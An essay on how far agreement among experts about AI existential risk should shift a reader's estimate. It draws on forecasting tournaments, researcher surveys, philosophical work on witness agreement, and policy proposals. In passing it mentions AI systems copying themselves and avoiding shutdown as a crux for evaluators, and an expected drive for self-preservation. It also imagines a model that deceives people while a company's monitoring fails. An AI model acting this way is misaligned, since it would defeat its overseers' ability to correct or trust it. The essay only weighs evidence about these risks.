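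At the start, the median worried participant gave a 25% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said it was because politicians and the public were paying more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4, which has little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

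The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. In the institute's example of a fairly informative crux, a worried participant starts at 25%, thinks some event is 20% likely, and would move to 6.2% if it happened and 29.7% if it didn't. (The weighted average, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, has to equal 25%, or she would already have changed her mind.) One of the best cruxes the two groups shared was whether an evaluation group like METR would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They could expect the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

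The institute traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group was more willing to rely on such arguments, and started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction when they arrived.

These shared outlooks probably shape each group's reaction to any new threat model, but they are not moods. How fast the world changes and what happened to large mammals when humans arrived are matters of fact, and people can argue about whether either is a good guide to AI. A gloomy person might find the mammal comparison more appealing, but that doesn't make it a worse argument.

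Another of the project's results is hard to explain by mood. The institute asked about the next thousand years and included outcomes short of extinction, such as AI halving the population or making most people miserable. The worried group gave a median probability of 40% and the sceptics gave 30%. Cheerful people would be unlikely to put the chance of such disasters as high as 30%. The sceptics' median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045.

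Timing explains only part of the gap. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over a thousand years, they would have put the chance of a bad outcome by 2100 at about 2.3%. Their estimate for an existential catastrophe by then was about a twentieth of that, so they must also have expected little danger in the early years or thought the worst outcomes much less likely than other bad outcomes. An existential catastrophe was defined as extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, which would exclude the comfortable but permanent loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

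The project also provides a small test of Cowen's claim about reflection. After eight weeks of reflection, the worried group was slightly less worried and the sceptics' views had barely changed, although the median sceptic had put in 80 hours. Garfinkel also became much less worried about accidents after going through the arguments carefully. Reflection may make people more pessimistic mainly in the first few months, and the worried participants were well past that stage. But at least among people who have already studied the subject, further thought doesn't reliably make them more pessimistic.

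### How the early forecasts turned out

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. AI had progressed faster than either group expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results on three standard tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

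| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column gives likelihood ratios in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. These ratios are far from independent, because anyone who expected AI to improve quickly would have done better on all four rows. The combined ratio is therefore probably closer to that of a single row than to the product of all four, about 65, which would be strong evidence.

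The experts' advantage did not extend to other subjects. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the most and least accurate forecasters had similar views on long-term risk. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. So the experts, who gave higher odds of extinction, were also more optimistic about clean energy. That looks more like a tendency to expect big changes, good or bad, than like pessimism. However, different experts answered the AI and climate questions.

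Newer surveys also suggest that the superforecasters were not simply optimists. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The experts gave 62% and the public 35%. The experts' estimates of a much larger catastrophe depended heavily on how fast AI advanced. They put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress was slow until 2030, and 10% if it was rapid. The share of all catastrophic risk that they attributed to AI also rose, from about 30% to 67%. Such a strong dependence on the speed of AI progress would be odd if their answers expressed only a general dread.

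### Tools and agents

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) looked for clusters of belief among AI researchers. He emailed about 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated how far they agreed with nine statements and how well they knew various technical terms.

Their answers formed two clusters. People who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that someone could always switch the systems off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Others expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves and thought researchers should be concerned. Field calls the two outlooks "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

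Clusters like these can form without a shared attitude to AI, because the beliefs in each one support each other. If a system is a tool with no goals, for example, it has no reason to resist being switched off. People who reason consistently from the same premise will therefore give correlated answers, as will people who share a general attitude to AI. But only a shared attitude would be expected to link beliefs that have no logical connection to the premise. Field's statement that some AI systems may deserve moral concern had little correlation with the others, which slightly favours the reasoning explanation.

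77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (78% in the paper's abstract). But 43% also agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Most respondents did not get their concern from the theoretical literature. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all, which is too low.) Even so, 51% expected advanced systems to develop drives such as self-preservation, which is close to what the term means. They may have worked this out for themselves, or picked it up from colleagues, news stories or films.

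Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. His data support this only weakly. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. People who are already worried also have more reason to read about AI safety. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme where Field did the study, and they were both familiar with the terms and very worried. An experiment in the same survey avoids these problems by randomly assigning each respondent one of four short articles to read, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about the danger of misaligned AI. Opinions barely moved, whichever article people read. One short article is limited exposure,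 but the result doesn't suggest that exposure to the arguments is enough to produce concern.

### What changed Russell's, Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Surveys measure what people believe at one moment, so finding out whether two people reached a belief separately requires looking at how each came to hold it. Russell, Hinton and Bengio, who are among the most influential people to have warned about AI, have all described how they came to be worried.

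Russell came to the subject first. His textbook with Peter Norvig has introduced generations of students to AI, and its first edition (1995) included a section on what would happen if the field succeeded. His later worry concerned the standard way of building AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue as well as it can. If they get the objective slightly wrong, a sufficiently capable machine will achieve something they don't want. Russell compares this to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. He credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who gave a similar warning in 1960. Russell has said that his alternative began on the Paris Metro, when he was listening to a choral piece he had to learn and thought that the purpose of AI should be the quality of human experience.

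Hinton's account rests on a comparison of how computers and brains learn. He had long assumed that AI would have to become more like the brain to match it, and that this would take 30 to 50 years or more. While working at Google on computers that would use as little energy as a brain, he came to think that digital systems had an advantage no brain could have, because thousands of copies of one model can each study different material and then combine what they have learned by averaging their internal numbers. People have to share what they know in sentences, which carry very little information by comparison. He was also impressed that a language model could explain why a joke was funny. In the spring of 2023 he concluded that digital intelligence might soon surpass biological intelligence.

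Bengio changed his mind in the same months, after using ChatGPT. He had thought human-level AI was probably decades away or more, and he shortened his estimate to between five and twenty years. He had already read the arguments about danger in *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book, but has said that he didn't take them to heart at the time, partly because he wanted to feel good about his own work.

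Mood affiliation doesn't explain these histories well. Hinton and Bengio had spent their careers making AI work, so they had strong reason to prefer a cheerful view of it, and Bengio describes a bias in that direction. But the three cases are not independent confirmations. Bengio had learned the argument about danger partly from Russell, and in 2023 he changed his mind about how soon it would matter. Hinton and Bengio were also reacting to the same generation of language models, which were good evidence that AI was advancing quickly but much weaker evidence that it would be dangerous.

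Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, saw the same models and still puts the risk of an existential catastrophe close to zero. A count that includes Hinton and Bengio because they became alarmed should also include him. Changes of mind also get more news coverage than unchanged views, so the public record probably overrepresents them.

### A small field with few funders

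In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into a single community, whose ways of recruiting members and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They examine web forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research and prize competitions. A student might read about AI risk on a forum, get advice from an organisation that recommends working on it, win a prize for an essay, and then take a job funded by the same few donors.

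Open Philanthropy, for example, paid for the 2023 collaboration, and its staff helped to find the worried participants, some of whom very likely worked in a field that Open Philanthropy supports. The participants' views may still be right, but their agreement is weak evidence for those views, because people who weren't worried would seldom have been in a position to be recommended.

Suppose 1,000 people look into AI risk, and only those who become worried go on to work on it. If the danger is real, 400 of them become worried, and if it isn't, 100 do. The field will be unanimous in both cases, so its unanimity isn't evidence either way. The proportion of the original 1,000 who became worried would be good evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4, but almost nobody records it, since people who lose interest in a subject rarely write about it.

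A funder can weaken this filter by paying for criticism. In 2023 Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its views on AI. One of the two top prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon, and the other to an essay arguing that human evolution gives no reason to expect AI systems to suddenly become misaligned. A community that only wanted to confirm its fears would not have chosen those two. But the prizes still went to people willing to argue on the funder's terms, which excludes critics who think the whole subject is a distraction.

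Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) are closer to that position. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk for unstated assumptions. Many papers treated AI as a rival to humans, a comparison the review traces to Alan Turing's imitation game. A considerable number described a loss of control in terms of machines becoming conscious or self-aware, and one predicted that AI would develop motives once it was aware of its own mortality. Few discussed who would own the computers or how institutions would respond.

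The main threat models don't depend on machine consciousness, though it would be a serious shared weakness if they did. The takeover models need systems that pursue goals, which a chess program does without any awareness, and the misuse and war models don't need even that. The review covers only papers listed in two academic databases, so it misses many of the blog posts and reports in which people worked out the main arguments. It also names the investor Marc Andreessen among those who helped bring concern about existential risk into American policy, although he is one of the best-known opponents of that concern. The review's point about institutions is stronger, because it resembles the complaint that threat models assume defences won't keep up.

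### What a follower's agreement adds

Shared sources reduce the value of agreement, but philosophers disagree about how much. In 2001 Alvin Goldman described the extreme case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. If the followers would repeat the guru's claim just as readily whether it was true or false, their beliefs add no evidence beyond the guru's own, no matter how many followers there are.

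Jennifer Lackey replied in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that most people who depend on a source are not like that. A scientist who learns a result from a colleague may check whether the colleague is reliable, watch for contrary evidence, and be able to defend the result herself. Her belief depends on his but still counts for something, because she might have rejected what he told her.

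In the earlier examples, a source's report of danger has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises a 5% probability to 13.6%. A second, fully independent report of the same quality would raise it to 32.1%, while a blind follower's agreement would leave it at 13.6%. If a careful reader accepts the source's report 90% of the time when the danger is real and 60% of the time when it isn't, her agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, and raises the probability to 19.1%. Her rejection has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25, and lowers the probability to 3.8%, below the original 5%. Her rejection is therefore stronger evidence than her agreement, so it matters whether a community would hear about it.

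On this view, Bengio's agreement with Russell counts for a fair amount. He read the argument, set it aside for several years, and accepted it only after seeing new evidence. Agreement counts for much less when someone signs a statement because people they admire signed it.

People who never consult each other can still be limited by what they have all read. Dietrich and Spiekermann's work on juries shows what happens when everyone relies on the same evidence. Suppose the shared evidence points to the right answer 80% of the time, and each person interprets it correctly 70% of the time. One person will be right 62% of the time (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, since someone who misreads misleading evidence ends up with the right answer). A majority of three will be right 67% of the time, and a majority of a very large group almost exactly 80%. Adding more people can't raise the figure above 80%, because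 they help to interpret the evidence correctly but can't make up for its faults. For AI, the shared evidence is mostly the behaviour of a few companies' models, along with a small number of experiments and some historical comparisons.

Shared sources are an even clearer problem for forecasts made by AI models. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing risk estimates from four leading models. Their median was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, compared with the expert panel's 2%. All four models came from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and were trained on much of the same human writing, including a good deal about AI risk. Their estimates ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, so they don't simply repeat one another. But if the estimates had been identical, it would be hard to tell whether the models had assessed the danger or reproduced what people had written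 about it.

### The same test for sceptics

Mood affiliation applies equally to people who aren't worried. In most of the examples Cowen gave in 2011, people felt an urgent need to counter some negative or pessimistic view. Someone who remembers failed predictions of doom, for instance, might dismiss a new warning because it sounds like the old ones. In 2023, Cowen interpreted nearly all the reactions to AI he saw, both optimistic and pessimistic, as ways of coping.

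Sceptics share sources too. Superforecasters earn that title in the same kind of contest, and many learned the same methods, such as starting from how often similar events have happened and revising their estimates in small steps. These methods work well for most questions. In the tournament, a simple rule that nothing would change did better than the typical individual forecaster, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. But the methods make superforecasters likely to be wrong together when something changes fast, as they were about AI. The nine superforecasters among the sceptics in 2023 should therefore not count as nine separate judgements that the risk is about one in a thousand.

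Other groups also predicted AI progress poorly. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median answer was that AI would not solve a famous open mathematical problem until about 2054, but it did so in less than two years. Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with various groups' predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most, and AI experts somewhat less. Todd takes the risks seriously and had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, but he also underestimated progress. He had expected AI to score 32% on a hard mathematics test by the end of 2026, and by September it had scored 94%.

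These errors are evidence against the assumption that the world will keep changing slowly, which supported much of the sceptics' case in 2023. The errors don't show that the worried group's starting point, that more intelligent species tend to displace less intelligent ones, applies to machines that people design and test.

Some sceptics have responded to the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how panel members rated the importance of AI by 2040, first in the summer of 2025 and again the following spring. They used a ten-point scale on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, roughly halving the gap between them. People who had merely adopted a mood would have been slower to change their answers. But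 both groups had watched the same systems improve over those nine months, so their closer agreement is more like one response to that evidence than two.

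## How far should agreement on a broadly worded conclusion move us?

Even people who share no sources will agree on a claim if it is broad enough. A detective would learn little if most witnesses to a robbery agreed that the robber was a man, but much more if two of them separately named the same man.

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis used witnesses to make a similar point in 1946. He imagined several people, none of them very reliable, who independently tell the same detailed story. Any one of them confirms the story only slightly, but their agreement can make it highly probable. Later philosophers have worked out how much this effect depends on the story's detail.

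### Eleven suspects

Suppose eleven people are equally likely to have committed the robbery, and two witnesses each name the culprit correctly half the time. A mistaken witness picks one of the ten innocent people at random, so she names any particular one of them 5% of the time. Both witnesses name Steve:

If Steve did it: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

If one of the others did it: 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

Since there are ten others, the probability that Steve did it is 0.25 / (0.25 + 10 × 0.0025), or 91%.

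Now suppose there are only two suspects, and each witness is still right half the time. If both witnesses are wrong, they must name the same person, because only one suspect is innocent. The probability that Steve did it is therefore 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25), or 50%, the same as before anyone spoke.

The headline conclusion about AI is like the case with two suspects, because people can only accept or reject it. Their agreement can still be informative if they judge such questions better than chance. If there are two suspects, and two witnesses who are each right 70% of the time name the same one, the probability that this suspect is guilty rises from 50% to 84%. With eleven suspects, it would rise from 9% to 98%.

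The calculation for eleven suspects also assumes that a mistaken witness is equally likely to name any innocent suspect. Suppose one suspect, Martin, has a long criminal record, and mistaken witnesses name him 80% of the time when he is innocent. If both witnesses name Martin, the probability that he did it rises only from 9% to 14%, but if both name Steve, the probability that Steve did it rises to 99%. Mistaken researchers are likewise more likely to name a hostile superintelligence, because films and novels made it familiar long before anyone built a capable system. Agreement between two researchers who separately worked out the same unfamiliar scenario would be stronger evidence.

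Philosophers have disagreed about whether agreement can make witnesses credible when none of them is credible alone. Laurence BonJour argued that it can, because if enough habitual liars independently told the same story, the only available explanation would eventually be that the story was true. Lewis thought it could not, a view that *Can we trust our memories?* (Olsson and Shogenji, 2004) calls his negative thesis.

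The reply to BonJour that Roche sets out in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* depends on the number of ways to lie. Suppose there are ten suspects, and twenty witnesses who do no better than chance all name Smith. The probability that Smith did it stays at 10%. A liar can name any of nine innocent suspects, so a witness who does no better than chance is nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller. The 10% figure seems wrong to anyone who pictures each witness as equally likely to be either, because such a witness would be right half the time, which is five times as often as chance.

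Agreement on a conclusion can be stronger evidence when people also agree on incidental details, according to *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014). In an invented case with ten equally likely suspects, each of two witnesses has a 10% chance of being a truth-teller and a 90% chance of being a liar who accuses an innocent suspect at random. If both accuse Smith, the probability of his guilt stays at 10%. If both also mention a green umbrella, and liars pick such a detail at random from a hundred possibilities, the probability rises to 92%, because two liars would rarely invent the same detail. Two researchers who had never been in contact would be agreeing on a similarly specific detail if they predicted the same odd behaviour at the same stage of training. The conclusion "AI carries a serious risk of catastrophe" contains no such detail.

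### Why specific agreement is more striking

Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, compares two witnesses who both say "Steve did it" with two who both say "Steve, Martin or David did it". Each pair agrees completely, but the first agreement is more striking. One way to measure the difference, which Olsson takes from Tomoji Shogenji, is

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)),

where A and B are the two statements. With eleven equally likely suspects, the measure is 11 when both witnesses name only Steve and 3.7 when both give the three names.

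A higher score doesn't mean that a statement is more likely to be true. "Steve, Martin or David did it" is always at least as probable as "Steve did it". In Olsson's example, two people agree on a tautology, which is certain to be true, so their agreement can't make it more probable. The headline conclusion about AI is at least as probable as any single threat model that leads to it, but it may have had much of that probability before we considered the experts' agreement.

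Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, make a similar comparison with tests that look for a faulty gene. They argue that confidence in the combined results depends on how expected the results were, how reliable the tests are and how well the results fit together. Suppose the gene could be in any of 100 places, and a test is five times as likely to point to an area if the gene is there than if it isn't. If two tests point to the same ten places, the probability that the gene is in one of them rises from 10% to 74%. If each test points to thirty places and they share only ten, the probability that the gene is in one of those ten rises to 50%.

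A researcher who expects an AI takeover and one who expects an engineered virus both predict a catastrophe, but their scenarios barely overlap.

### Experts who name different mechanisms

Suppose there are ten possible mechanisms, at most one of which is real. If a catastrophe is coming, each expert has a 50% chance of naming the right mechanism, an 18% chance of naming one of the nine wrong ones, and a 32% chance of expecting no catastrophe. If none is coming, each has a 30% chance of wrongly naming a mechanism. The experts err independently and are equally likely to name any of the wrong mechanisms. The table shows how far their agreement should move a reader who starts with a 5% probability of catastrophe.

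| What the reader hears | Likelihood ratio | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| One expert predicts a catastrophe | 2.3 | 10.7% |
| Two predict one and name different mechanisms | 2.6 | 11.9% |
| Two predict one, mechanisms unknown | 5.1 | 21.3% |
| Two predict one and name the same mechanism | 28 | 59.7% |

A second expert who names a different mechanism hardly changes the reader's estimate of the risk. He agrees with the first expert that a catastrophe is coming, but gives a reason to think she is wrong about how it will happen. If neither expert had named a mechanism, the reader's estimate would have been 21.3%. A statement without mechanisms, like the 2023 extinction statement, can therefore look stronger than it would if every signatory had added an explanation.

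However, in the table, naming one mechanism counts as rejecting the other nine. Many researchers name the danger they study but think the others are real too. Their different answers weaken the agreement much less, so the reader should stay closer to 21%.

### How wording creates agreement

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project shows how much agreement can depend on the question. The final median forecasts of the worried and sceptical groups differed by a factor of about 170 for an existential catastrophe by 2100 (20% and 0.12%), but only by a factor of 1.3 for a broad set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years (40% and 30%). The second gap was smaller because the question was different, not because the participants had resolved their dispute.

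The broader question covered a longer period and also counted lesser disasters, so we can't tell from the medians which change did more to narrow the gap. One reader of the results held views close to the worried group's, but thought extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general.

A long list of dangers can also make a broad claim look well supported. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes to each of 18 kinds of risk, including weapons, environmental harm and inequality. If each chance were exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they always happened together. The study did not assess this joint probability, and it describes the outcomes as probably correlated.

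People can also agree on what would follow from an event while disagreeing about whether it will happen. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Daniel Kokotajlo and two colleagues, who expect AI to transform the world soon, look for agreement with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect gradual change. All five accept that AI able to do virtually everything people can would not be a normal technology if companies deployed it within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor concede little by accepting this, because they don't expect companies to deploy such AI that soon.

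### How far a reader should move

The next table applies the earlier calculation for shared bias to four sources that all report danger. Each source would report danger 60% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't, unless a shared bias made all four report it either way. Each column shows how likely a reader should think the danger is after hearing all four reports.

| Chance of a shared bias | Reader starts at 1% | Reader starts at 5% | Reader starts at 20% |
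|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.0% | 81.0% | 95.3% |
| 1% | 10.8% | 38.6% | 74.9% |
| 5% | 3.3% | 15.0% | 45.7% |
| 10% | 2.1% | 10.1% | 34.8% |
| 25% | 1.4% | 6.8% | 25.7% |
| 50% | 1.1% | 5.6% | 22.0% |

All the inputs are illustrative, and the chance of a shared bias affects the result most. For the reader who starts at 5%, raising that chance from zero to 10% lowers her final estimate from 81% to 10.1%. If the sources instead raised false alarms 30% of the time rather than 20%, her estimate would still reach 46%. Broad wording makes false alarms more common, because more people will accept a vague warning whether or not there is much danger.

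The researchers who worry about AI share so much reading, recruitment and funding that a figure below 5% would be hard to defend. A range of 10% to 25% seems more reasonable, though nobody has measured it. In that range, agreement should move a reader who starts at 5% to between 7% and 10%. That is a noticeable change, but she will still be much closer to where she started than to someone who began at 20%. So two readers can hear the same experts and still disagree widely without either making a mistake.

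The reader also has to avoid counting the agreement twice. Someone who starts at 20% because she has read that many experts are worried has already adjusted for their agreement.

Dissent from outside the group can cancel most of the effect of agreement. Suppose a fifth source, as accurate as the others but not exposed to their shared bias, reports no danger. This halves the odds of danger. With a 10% chance of shared bias among the first four, the reader who had moved from 5% to 10.1% should drop to 5.3%.

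None of these calculations uses the experts' reasons, which can matter more than their conclusions. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, gives an example with an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back, then say how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them (none or two). If 10% of the balls are white, someone who drew a white ball will answer 10%, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. When both answer 10%, averaging their answers also gives 10%, but an observer who works out why they gave that answer will realise that both drew white, so the number is certainly even.

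Two safety researchers could be in the same position. One has discovered that a company's monitoring doesn't work, and the other has discovered that the company's model deceives people. Each thinks a disaster is unlikely because she assumes the part she hasn't examined is sound. Their estimates alone would reassure someone who would be alarmed to learn both findings.

In Mongin's example, the two people would correct themselves if they told each other their answers. The participants in the 2023 project did exchange their reasons and estimates, but the estimates barely changed, so undisclosed findings of this kind probably don't explain much of their disagreement.

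### Agreeing on what to do

People don't need to agree on a probability before they act. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that policy should be the same whether the chance of most of humanity dying was 1% or 25%.

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) describes how people settle disputes without agreeing on principles. In an incompletely theorized agreement, people accept a particular result and a fairly narrow explanation for it. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more specific. For example, two judges might both rule that an employer has to pay a dismissed worker, although one cares about fairness and the other about efficient labour markets.

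Agreement on the headline conclusion about AI is nearly the reverse of this, because people agree on an abstract claim and disagree about the particulars. An agreement of Sunstein's kind would concern a specific measure, such as a rule requiring AI companies to let outsiders test their models.

Even agreement on a specific measure can carry little weight. Mongin calls unanimity spurious when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. He imagines a poor country that could build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to bring in foreign goods and habits that will end the old way of life. The others cherish that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect so little traffic that nothing much will change. Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat their unanimity as a reason to pay for the bridge.

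This support is fragile. Suppose the traditionalists value an influx at −10, a little convenient trade at +2 and no bridge at 0. If they think an influx is 10% likely, the bridge is worth 0.1 × (−10) + 0.9 × 2, or +0.8, to them. If they think it is more than one-sixth likely, they should oppose the bridge. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* mentions a starker case, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

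This suggests testing an AI policy by asking whether each side would still want it if the other side's forecast turned out to be right. Export controls on advanced chips may fail this test, because someone who supports them to win a race and someone who supports them to end it can't both get what they want. Marsh explains in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that a larger American lead might push China towards an agreement to slow down, or might make the United States less willing to sign one.

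Kokotajlo, Narayanan and their colleagues found better measures. They all agree that current AI systems should not control nuclear weapons or other critical systems. They also want companies to disclose their safety precautions, independent auditors to examine the systems, and governments to protect whistleblowers and build up technical expertise. Governments will need this information quickly if AI improves explosively, and it will still help them regulate AI if it improves slowly.

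Both sides also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. AI had solved famous open problems in mathematics by the end of 2026, so both sides were wrong about at least one field. Their case for audits and whistleblower protection doesn't depend on that forecast.

### Measures for one mechanism and for several

Measures against one mechanism can increase the danger from another. Kenton, Orr and colleagues (2025), writing for Google DeepMind, treat misuse and misalignment as separate technical problems. They want to prevent misuse by using security, monitoring and limits on access to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them. But in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), the computer scientist Boaz Barak points out that limits on access can also concentrate power by leaving the best systems with a few companies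 or officials. That danger calls for wider distribution and more openness.

Progress on misalignment has a similar drawback. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that many current alignment techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, because they make systems more useful to whoever controls them. They think alignment methods that avoid this problem are possible in principle.

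Suppose three experts all put the total risk of catastrophe at 20%. Each assigns 14% to a different mechanism and 3% to each of the other two. A measure that removes a quarter of the risk from every mechanism lowers the total by 5 percentage points on all three views. Another measure removes 80% of the risk from the first expert's main mechanism but increases the risk from the second expert's by half. The first expert expects it to lower the total by 9.7 points and the third by 0.9 points, but the second expects it to raise the total by 4.6 points. The experts' agreement on 20% is therefore a good reason to adopt the first measure, but it doesn't help in deciding whether to adopt the second.

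Few real measures work equally well against every threat, but some help against more threats than others. Barak wants legislatures, courts and the press to have access to strong AI so they can monitor governments that use it. This would help against a dictatorship and perhaps against a gradual loss of control. He also recommends early detection of viruses, faster vaccines and better protective equipment. These help against only one of the AI threat models, but they are worth having anyway because they also help against natural pandemics.

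Marsh is confident about only a few proposals, among them a registry of advanced chips and a congressional committee on advanced AI. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) likewise propose building government capacity now and avoiding heavy regulation in the short term. Such steps mostly prepare governments to act later. They would not be enough if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, and they also have risks. Marsh concedes that bringing more AI experts into government could make it easier for the executive to concentrate power.

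Whether the experts' agreement should change a decision depends on how much loss the measure itself would cause. Suppose a modest measure would cause a thousandth of the loss a catastrophe would and remove a quarter of the risk. It is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.001 / 0.25, or 0.4%. A drastic measure, such as a long worldwide pause, might cause 5% of the loss a catastrophe would and remove 80% of the risk, so it is worth adopting if the risk is above 6.25%. A reader who initially puts the risk at 5% should support the modest measure before she hears from any expert. After hearing four experts agree, she should also support the pause if she puts the chance of a shared bias at 10% or 25%, but not if she puts it at 50%.
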